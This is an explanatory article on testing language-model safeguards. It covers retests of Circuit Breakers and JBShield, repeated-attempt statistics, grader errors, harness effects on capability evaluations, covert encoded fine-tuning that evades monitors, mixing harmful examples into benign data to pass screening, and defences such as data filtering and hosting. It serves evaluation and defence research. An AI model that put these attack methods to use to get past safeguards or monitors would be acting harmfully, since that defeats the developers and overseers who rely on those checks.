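Circuit Breakers had already failed a retest a year earlier. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training method that reroutes a model's internal representations of harmful content so that the model can't continue a harmful answer. Its designers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and tested them against an unusually powerful attack. The attack directly changes the embeddings, which are the arrays of numbers that represent each input token inside the model, so it doesn't have to find words that would produce them. The attack succeeded on only 15.7% of harmful requests for the Mistral model and 9.6% for the Llama model.

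Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these rates were suspiciously low, because in other fields an attacker with unlimited control over the numbers going into a model nearly always succeeds. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they switched to a different optimizer. They also replaced the attack's starting point, a row of x's, because the model would begin the harmful answer as the attacker wanted and then continue with more x's.

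| Attack | Mistral model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler didn't tune any of this, and the changes in the second row required no extra computing. For the last row, they collected an answer after every five steps of the attack and counted a request as broken if any of the 20 answers was harmful. The new optimizer and starting point fixed a weak attack. The original limit on answers was closer to a compliance assumption, because anyone who runs the model can generate 20.

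The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without Circuit Breakers, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed against every method it tested. The result therefore doesn't single out Circuit Breakers as a bad defense. The paper also uses a more informative test, in which the attacker controls only a small part of each embedding, for example 112 of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma 2 9B. This test can show differences in how much control defenses withstand.

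Users of a hosted model can send only text, so the embedding attack matters mainly for open weights. But the reinforcement-learning attack that Nasr and colleagues used on Circuit Breakers works through text, and it also succeeded 100% of the time.

Even an attack aimed at a particular defense can be too weak. JBShield, a more recent detector, looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are above their thresholds. JBShield's designers tested it with GCG, a standard attack that adds text to a request and improves it token by token. They modified GCG to weaken the harmful-content signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B.

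*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an attack that better exploits JBShield's need for both signals. It pushes the harmful-content signal below its threshold, leaves the other one active, and suppresses the internal direction that makes the model refuse. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the version of JBShield that also intervenes in the model's activity, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't stop the attack.

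Simpler modifications of GCG didn't work consistently, and Derya and Sunar tried three designs before settling on this one. A tester who gave up after the first design would have made JBShield look stronger than it is.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks whether the refusal signal looks normal across several layers and positions. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. That's encouraging, especially because the attacker had full knowledge of the defense. But JBShield had also withstood an adaptive attack by its own designers, so the replacement should be retested by someone motivated to break it.

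### What happens after 500 attempts

Most harnesses send each request once or a few times, but an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 attempts and reaches 99.3% after 500. A defense that blocks 99% of attempts at a request therefore offers almost no protection against someone willing to leave a script running overnight.

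This helps explain how the contestants beat every challenge even though most of their attempts failed. When Prompt Sandwiching protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would have a 63% chance of including at least one success.

Real attempts are often not independent. If the model uses greedy decoding and the attacker repeats the same prompt, it will normally give the same answer each time, so 500 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A provider can also suspend an account after a few suspicious requests. But an attacker who learns from each failure raises p, which is why the search attack could succeed after a dozen or so queries.

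A more common mistake is to put a benchmark's average success rate into the formula. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts across 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 500 attempts on each will break about 99 of them. But if the attack always works on one request and never on the other 99, the average is still 1%, and 500 attempts on each will break only that one.

Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attacks by Hughes and colleagues on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each separate request, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average usually rose much more slowly, following

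−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the attack. The slowdown comes from a few requests with a very small p, which hold out long after the rest have been broken. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because it had no such requests. The attackers broke all 159 within their budget, and the average rose faster than this curve.

A tester can avoid the averaging mistake by measuring p separately for each request, but this tends to underestimate the danger. Suppose the true p for some request is 1 in 300. There is a 72% chance that 100 attempts will produce no success. The tester will then put p = 0 into the formula and predict that no number of attempts will succeed, when 1,000 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

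Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how large this error is. They predicted success after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, then made the other attempts to check. Their own method, SABER, assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It then predicts

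success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

where α describes how many requests have a very small p. If 80% of requests are broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 92%.

| Attack and model | Simple formula | SABER | Measured after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
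| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

Across all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the simple formula was off by 12 points on average and SABER by 1.7. The measured rates ranged from 72% to 100%. Text augmentation only makes random changes to letters and capitalization. On GPT-4.1-mini, it did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, when each had one attempt, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. A tester who gave each attack one attempt would have picked the wrong one as the strongest.

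Evaluators also need to report how they combine the attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, because it studies attacks that work reliably. If each of 10 independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the attack's success rate is 99.9% when one success is enough and 0.1% when all ten must succeed. The stricter count makes sense for studying reliability, but a defense's developer shouldn't use it to reassure anyone about an attacker who needs only one answer.

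### Format and grading

The format of a test can hide what a model knows, as it did with TAR, the defense that trains against simulated fine-tuning. On questions related to bioweapons, TAR's first version scored about 25% in the usual multiple-choice format, but above 45% once Qi and colleagues added the chat template and graded the full answers. With the template, the model mostly answered in sentences that didn't start with an answer letter, so the letter it ranked highest was no longer a fair measure of its knowledge.

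The model still had some of the knowledge, since someone who asked it the questions directly would have got nearly twice as many right answers as the standard score implied. Qi and colleagues note that a model can lose the ability to produce the correct letter but still explain the answer. Nobody can test every format, but a claim that a model lacks some knowledge should at least hold when the model is tested with the chat template its users will use and its full answers are read.

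Graders can also make a system look less safe than it is. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it. Language models are well known to do this, so the high score was not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. In the contest, the automatic scoring made enough mistakes that they had human judges rule on appeals.

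Checking attacks that appear to have failed is important too. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers from the attacked models and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful. They also read 20 that it had marked as harmless and found that three were harmful. A tester who reviews only the apparent successes will correct only the errors that make a defense look worse, which biases the results in its favor.

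Repeated attempts raise the chance that a grading error is counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, and its errors are independent, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of a false success on a request that the model always refuses. Such errors could partly explain some of the very high success rates after many attempts. Results also depend on the judge. After 1,000 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, text augmentation had a success rate of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another. Somebody should read the answer before a tester reports a success on the 800th attempt.

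### Tests that understate what a model can do

Developers also test whether a model is able to help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so any flaw in the harness that limits the model's performance makes the model look safer. If a developer concludes from a default setup that the model lacks an ability, that conclusion depends on users keeping the same setup.

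Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for the previous version. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it becomes too long to fit.

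| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The adapted harness was better and, at every level, cheaper, so a user would have no reason to prefer the standard one. If this had been a test of hacking, with extra safeguards required at a score of 50%, a developer who used the standard harness with low reasoning effort would have measured 17.5% and released the model without the extra safeguards. Any customer who then turned on the provider's normal settings would have had a model that scores 98%.

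The settings involved are ordinary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, so its customers already have them.

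ARC-AGI-3 consists of harmless games, and the size of the gap may not carry over to tests of biology or hacking. A multiple-choice exam, for example, gives a model little to remember between questions. Long, multi-step tasks are more like these games, and they include much of what a serious attacker would want a model to do. Testers of dangerous capabilities should therefore use the provider's best settings, give the model the tools customers can give it, and try to improve the setup before reporting a low score.

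### What fixed benchmarks are good for

ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping a standard harness. It gives every model the same simple interface, so score differences are more likely to come from the models than from the engineers who set up the test. When OpenAI published its higher score, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

A custom harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder reports that in earlier tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill behind the first score evidently came from the people who built the harness. Their help should be excluded when measuring the model's intelligence, but counted when estimating what a criminal could do with the model, because the criminal can build a harness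 too. However, the 0% score suggests that a harness built for one task may not work on the next.

Comparisons still depend on which harness the models share. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, presumably with each company's adapted setup.

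The results of adaptive tests, by contrast, can be hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues warn of this in their own results, because they followed each defense's own benchmark and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 98% against RPO therefore don't show that PIGuard is safer. Results also depend on the testers' skill and patience, and few companies can afford 500 contestants every time they update a model.

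Fixed attacks are useful for routine checks. A company can run the same prompts on every new version and find out within hours if an update has weakened its refusals. It also needs to run them on an undefended model, because if the attacks never succeed even there, the benchmark can't detect differences between defenses. Passing a fixed test is only weak evidence that a defense works, though failing one is good evidence that it is broken.

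ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores from both harnesses, and safeguard developers could likewise publish labeled results for fixed and adaptive attacks. A large gap between the two results would suggest that the safeguard works mainly against people who use old prompts.

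## Enforcing an assumption or removing the need for it

When a safeguard fails because an attacker changed a setting, the developer can prevent attackers from changing that setting or switch to a safeguard that doesn't depend on it. Hosting the model keeps attackers from changing many of the settings. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the best-tested way to make safety depend less on the settings.

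### What hosting fixes

A provider that hosts a model controls its chat template, sampling code, filters and weights. Some defenses that do nothing for open-weight models therefore work well for hosted models, including output filters and the decoding method that preserves refusals at high temperatures. The provider can still give customers some of this control. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, became far easier to attack when customers could write the start of its answers.

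Hosting also produces logs, so the provider can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Casper and colleagues add that a host can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its usage policy. Nobody can do these things reliably for downloaded weights.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page in its developer documentation, describes how a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can label each request with an identifier for the person who made it. If OpenAI's monitoring finds signs of abuse, OpenAI may withhold the answer while it runs more checks, and the person sees nothing if those checks fail. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it may block that person without blocking the company's other users. OpenAI applies such restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

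This system makes a small compliance assumption of its own. The company's software supplies the identifier, and a dishonest company could invent a new one for every request. The provider must therefore also limit the company's account as a whole.

### What hosting leaves to the attacker

Attackers still choose the wording of their requests, and the adaptive attacks on hosted models show how effective that can be. They also choose how many accounts to open. Suppose a provider suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, and each request has an independent 1% chance of success. One account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success, but 20 accounts give about 87%. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider can stop one person from opening many accounts.

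An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, then combine the answers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get from OpenAI's hosted o3 by splitting tasks or evading refusals.

Logs help against splitting if all the questions go to one provider. If the attacker spreads them over three providers, no single log contains the whole task. The attacker can also give the openly harmful parts to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse and use a stronger hosted model only for the difficult, innocent-looking parts. A claim that a hosted model refuses harmful requests doesn't cover this attack, because the hosted model never receives one.

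### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service is harder to secure. The provider can enforce most of the training recipe, including the number of steps and the training objective, but the customer supplies the data that determine what the model learns. Stanford HAI concludes that access to fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

To guard against an attack, the provider can screen the uploaded examples, mix in examples of refusals, test the model after training, and filter what the customer later sends and receives. As of March 2025, Microsoft did at least two of these in its Azure service. It rejected a training job if the data contained harmful content above a set severity, and it evaluated the trained model before the customer could deploy it. When it rejected a job, it told the customer which categories of harm it had found. An honest customer needs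 that information to fix the data, but it also helps an attacker adjust the next attempt.

### Why checking examples one at a time can fail

Most screening looks at each example separately. Let c(x) be 1 if the check flags example x and 0 otherwise. The provider accepts a dataset D = {x₁, …, xₙ} if

c(x₁) = c(x₂) = … = c(xₙ) = 0

The harm depends on what the model learns from dataset D as a whole, but the provider assumes that a harmful dataset must contain some examples that look harmful by themselves.

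In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) broke that assumption by training GPT-4 to communicate in an encoding that the provider's checks couldn't read. OpenAI had given them access to its fine-tuning service to look for weaknesses. When they submitted their harmful examples in plain English, the screening flagged 99% of them and rejected the job, but it accepted the encoded version.

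After training, the model carried out 99.4% of harmful instructions given in the encoding, compared with 0.6% for the original GPT-4. It refused all the same instructions in plain English, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test. An output filter based on GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers.

The model did worse on a reasoning test in the encoding than GPT-4 did in English, though it still beat Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't learn the encoding effectively, which suggests that stronger models may be more vulnerable to the attack.

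The fine-tuned model identified its own encoded answers as harmful 99.2% of the time. A provider could use it as a filter, but the attacker who trained it could also train it to label harmful answers as safe. Halawi and colleagues suggest limiting fine-tuning of the most capable models to trusted partners and monitoring how they use it.

Encoded text looks strange, so a provider could reject anything it can't understand. The attacks in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) avoid this defense because every training example and every later exchange is one that an honest customer might produce. The model conveys the harmful information through small variations in its wording, which mean nothing to someone who sees only one exchange.

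They fine-tuned GPT-4o and asked it multiple-choice questions about making explosives and stealing copyrighted material. They also built two monitors that were stronger than OpenAI's screening of the training data. One looked for violations of OpenAI's rules and the other for anything suspicious. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a refusal or a block.

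| Attack on GPT-4o | No monitor (explosives / copyright) | Both monitors (explosives / copyright) |
|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, cipher | 62.3% / 100% | 16.4% / 28.2% |
| Halawi and colleagues, hidden message | 90.2% / 94.9% | 34.4% / 23.1% |
| Davies and colleagues, version 1 | 98.4% / 100% | 96.7% / 100% |
| Davies and colleagues, version 2 | 98.4% / 100% | 82.0% / 87.2% |

The monitors worked quite well against the older attacks and badly against the new ones. Stricter monitors wouldn't solve the problem, because a check that rejects these exchanges must also reject the same exchanges from honest customers.

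The practical danger is smaller than the table suggests. The test sets had only 61 and 39 questions, and choosing one of four options conveys just two bits of information. Davies and colleagues sketch a method for spelling out free text one letter at a time, but they didn't test it. A page of 2,000 letters would take about 2,000 requests, which a provider might notice in its logs. They acknowledge that other attacks are more practical. Their result is best read as a limit on one kind of check, however good that check becomes.

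### FAR.AI's tests of hosted models

A less subtle attack worked against the services available in 2025. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, applied the method it is named after to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, two Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku. The same method later did best against most of the open-weight models in *TamperBench*. OpenAI's service and Amazon's, which offered the Claude model, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got past the screening by mixing a few harmful examples into mostly harmless data.

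The strongest form of the attack raised StrongREJECT scores close to the maximum on every model. Several strong prompt-only attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. A training job cost about $50 on average. Removing GPT-4.1's refusals took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

Screening helped somewhat, because it forced the attacker to dilute the harmful data. Google's service also accepted undiluted data, so the two could be compared directly. Undiluted data raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 50 percentage points more than diluted data did, but the gap was only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A screening threshold that protects one model may therefore do little for the next, so the provider has to retest it for each release.

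*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on the same project, points out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks on the hosted models. With such a filter in place, an attacker would need something like the encoded method, which takes more skill and makes the model less capable. A second monitor for suspicious text would stop many of those attempts as well.

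### Auditing the whole training job

If checking training examples one at a time misses an attack, the provider can examine the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that does this. The agent could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, write code, and run a safety test adapted to what it found. For example, if the data seemed to teach a cipher, the agent could ask harmful questions in that cipher. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

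The agent audited eight attacks and five harmless training jobs, 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reading only the data detected 23.1%, and running only a standard safety test detected 19.4%. The agent caught every type of attack at least some of the time, including the encoded ones.

This is real progress on attacks that ordinary screening misses, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain. It comes from 100 audits of five harmless jobs, so 1% means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with all its tools detected only 6.2% of attacks. (A smaller set of tools did better there, at 45.3%.)

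Attacks are also likely to be rare. If 10 out of 10,000 training jobs are malicious, an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 6 malicious jobs and 100 harmless ones. A provider could reasonably send those 106 jobs to human reviewers, but not ban the customers automatically. The attacker also writes the data that the auditor reads, so Egler and colleagues also consider attackers who add documents just to distract it.

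### How OpenAI's service changed in 2026

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide tells developers that new users can no longer get access. The company's published timeline has three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organizations also lost access if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
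- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027. It gives no reason for closing the platform, so the decision isn't evidence that it found the attacks impossible to stop.

Closing the fine-tuning service enforces the assumption completely, because customers can no longer change the weights. But honest customers lose a useful product, and some may fine-tune open-weight models instead, where nobody screens the data.

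### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training and most tamper-resistance methods try to suppress something a model has already learned. *Pretraining data filtering* removes the relevant material from the text the developer first trains the model on, so the model never learns it. A tampering attack can only bring back knowledge that the weights contain. If the knowledge isn't there, the attacker also has to supply it, so their choice of script, learning-rate schedule or answer opening should matter much less.

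O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, carried out the most thorough test. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and they measured this with questions that are harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, which covered more than 90% of the collection.
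2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether each document really concerned the dangerous subject.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. One version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.42% of those in the main training stage. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

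Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the usual four-option benchmark. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their general abilities showed no loss.

In the main tampering attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. They did this four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by versions of circuit breaking, the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

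This is much better evidence of missing knowledge than RepNoise or TAR had, since harmless data restored none of it. The attack could have been more varied, as all four runs used the same learning rate. The researchers also report averages instead of the worst run. Another attack, which altered the models' internal activity, raised scores on the multiple-choice test. It failed on the version without visible options, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge.

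O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per processor-hour. They think finding good training data would be harder, noting that the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates an attacker's expense, because an attacker doesn't need to write the test questions. But data for a dangerous task might be harder to find than data for the harmless substitute in this experiment.

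### Filtering more precisely

Deleting whole documents also deletes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering worked better as the models grew. For the largest model, training on unfiltered data reached the same performance on medical text with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and the researchers could still train them to refuse medical questions.

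The 7,000 figure measures how little the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it the subject afterwards. Against fine-tuning attacks, Rathi and Radford found their method ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, which is good but much less dramatic. *DETER* (2026) tries to make the subject harder to learn later by using the dangerous text during pretraining instead of discarding it, and its main comparison is with filtering.

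### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

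Filtering removes the assumption about the attacker's training recipe but adds the assumption that the attacker can't find the missing information elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for a long project in which the model has to combine many papers and correct the user's mistakes.

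The same weakness can be useful to a host, which could run a filtered model for everyone but connect it to a database of sensitive research only for vetted customers. The host can't enforce this restriction if the weights are open, because anyone can then connect the model to any database.

Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data hadn't been cut this way. After they removed refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

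That result is consistent with the success of O'Brien and colleagues, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject from it. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance of deleting all ten is about 1 in 1,000. A developer who says "we filtered the training data" should therefore report how much material on the subject remained and show that the model lacks knowledge of it.

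How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but works poorly for narrower topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills with both good and bad uses, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still write a convincing scam email, so preventing that kind of misuse requires refusal training or hosting.

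Finally, filtering can't repair a model that is already public, so the developer has to train a new one.

### Ways to keep some control over a release

Developers who want to give people more than a hosted model but keep some control can delay releasing the weights, withhold part of the model, or tie the weights to particular hardware.

In a *staged release*, the developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues describe this as a chance to look for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the plan before it is too late. The provider enforces the template, filters and request limits while the model is hosted, but this enforcement ends when the weights are released.

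Staged release adds the assumption that early misuse predicts later misuse. It may not, because users can't edit the weights during the hosted stage, so a lack of misuse in the logs is evidence only about the attacks they could try. The developer should therefore run its own tampering tests during that stage.

*Split deployment* means releasing some of a model's layers and keeping the others on the provider's server. Nobody can run the complete model without contacting the server, so the provider can count requests, refuse them or shut the model down. But the provider may see only the internal numbers passed between the two parts, in which case it would need a filter that works on those numbers.

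The new assumption is that attackers can't build a replacement for the missing layers. Building one can be hard, as the attempt to retrain OpenStamp's last layer from scratch showed. But an attacker here could also collect the server's answers and train the replacement to imitate them, which may be much easier. A developer would have to test that attack with a realistic number of requests before relying on the split.

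*Hardware locking* means encrypting the weights so that only an approved chip, running approved software, can use them. If it works, it enforces the template, sampling code and filters on the user's own machine, even offline. The user can still choose the wording of the prompt and, unless the chip counts attempts, how many to make.

Locking a model to a chip also assumes that the chip will keep its secret from an owner who has unlimited time to attack it. Arce and colleagues warned software designers against this kind of trust in the user's device. If one person extracts the weights and publishes them, the lock no longer protects anything. Split or locked models also aren't fully open-weight, because people can't freely run and modify them, so a developer who chooses either gives up some of the benefits of openness.

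### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each row of the table starts with an assumption that failed a test. If the last column describes something a likely attacker could do with little effort, the developer needs a further remedy or a narrower claim.

| Failed assumption | Available remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users keep the recommended template, system prompt and sampling settings | Host the model and offer few options | Adaptive wording; tasks split into harmless parts |
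| Users leave the filter on | Run it on the provider's server | Encoded text; harmful requests the filter misses |
| Attackers make only a few attempts | Limit requests per verified person | Extra accounts; other providers |
| Fine-tuning customers supply honest data | Audit the whole job, filter the answers, restrict access to vetted customers | Attacks that the audit misses; vetted customers who turn out to be dishonest |
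| Attackers fine-tune open weights with the tested recipe, or don't edit them at all | Filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data | Information supplied in the prompt or in new training data; harms that need no special knowledge |
| Early users behave like later attackers | Run tampering tests before releasing the weights | Attacks invented after release |
| People who run the model themselves use the approved software | Split deployment or hardware locking | Rebuilt layers; weights extracted from a chip |
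| The user's software adds the watermark | Host the model, or put the mark in the weights before the first release | Paraphrasing; fine-tuning; unmarked models |
| Forgers use the tested script on published pictures | None for pictures already published | Every later method of cleaning or training |
| Users get no more from a model than the standard harness does | Test with the best setup and tools available | Better setups that users build later |

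## Writing a claim that states its assumptions

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, gives a safe a TL-15 rating if the safe can withstand an expert burglar who has a limited set of common tools and 15 minutes to work. Qi and colleagues use this rating as an example of how to limit a security claim.

The rating doesn't cover a burglar who has an hour or a tool outside the set, and that burglar may well get in. But it still lets a jeweler whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes see that the safe is good enough, and one whose shop is empty all weekend see that it isn't. A label that just said "burglar-resistant" wouldn't help either of them, and calling a model "tamper-resistant" is no more informative.

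### Nine things to state

Written out in full, a claim about a safeguard has this form:

for every attack a in A: if capability(a) ≥ κ, then harm(a) ≤ ε

A is the set of attacks that the attacker's access, tools and budget allow, harm(a) is the harm an attack achieves, and ε is the promised bound. capability(a) measures how useful the model still is after the attack, and κ is the least that an attacker would settle for. (A burglar who burns the banknotes while cutting through the door hasn't achieved much.)

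Testers can try only some set T of attacks, so the most they can report is

W = max harm(a), over the attacks a in T with capability(a) ≥ κ

Even if W is below ε, a reader still has to get from T to A. For that, the reader needs to know what T contained, what keeps real attackers inside A, and what could make the result out of date. This gives nine fields:

1. Protected outcome: the harm the safeguard should prevent, how to measure it, and the bound ε.
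2. Attacker access: what the attacker can see and change.
3. Tools in scope: the kinds of attack the claim covers, and the known kinds it leaves out.
4. Budget: steps, examples, queries, money or time.
5. Capability to keep: the floor κ, measured against the undefended reference.
6. Enforcement: for each limit in fields 2 to 4, what stops an attacker from ignoring it.
7. Attacks tried: the set T, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
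8. Worst result: W, with the attack that produced it.
9. Retest events: what would make the developer test again.

An audit of who controls each setting provides most of the information for field 6. Compliance assumptions show up in this field because the accurate entry is often "nothing".

### Why averages mislead

Tamirisa and colleagues originally summarized TAR's resistance as an average over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues found that, in the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were variants of one fine-tuning attack on a single dataset that differed in settings such as learning rate, optimizer and batch size. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which broke the defense.

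Some invented numbers show how much an average can hide. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% on a four-option test, which is no better than guessing, and two attacks raise it to 60%. The average is

(26 × 25% + 2 × 60%) / 28 = 27.5%

An attacker who reads these results will pick one of the two attacks that worked and have a 60% success rate, even though the defense looks almost completely successful.

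The average also depends on how many failed attacks the tester runs. If the tester adds another 28 variants that leave the model at 25%, the average falls to 26.25% even though the defense is no stronger. Adding attacks can't lower the maximum.

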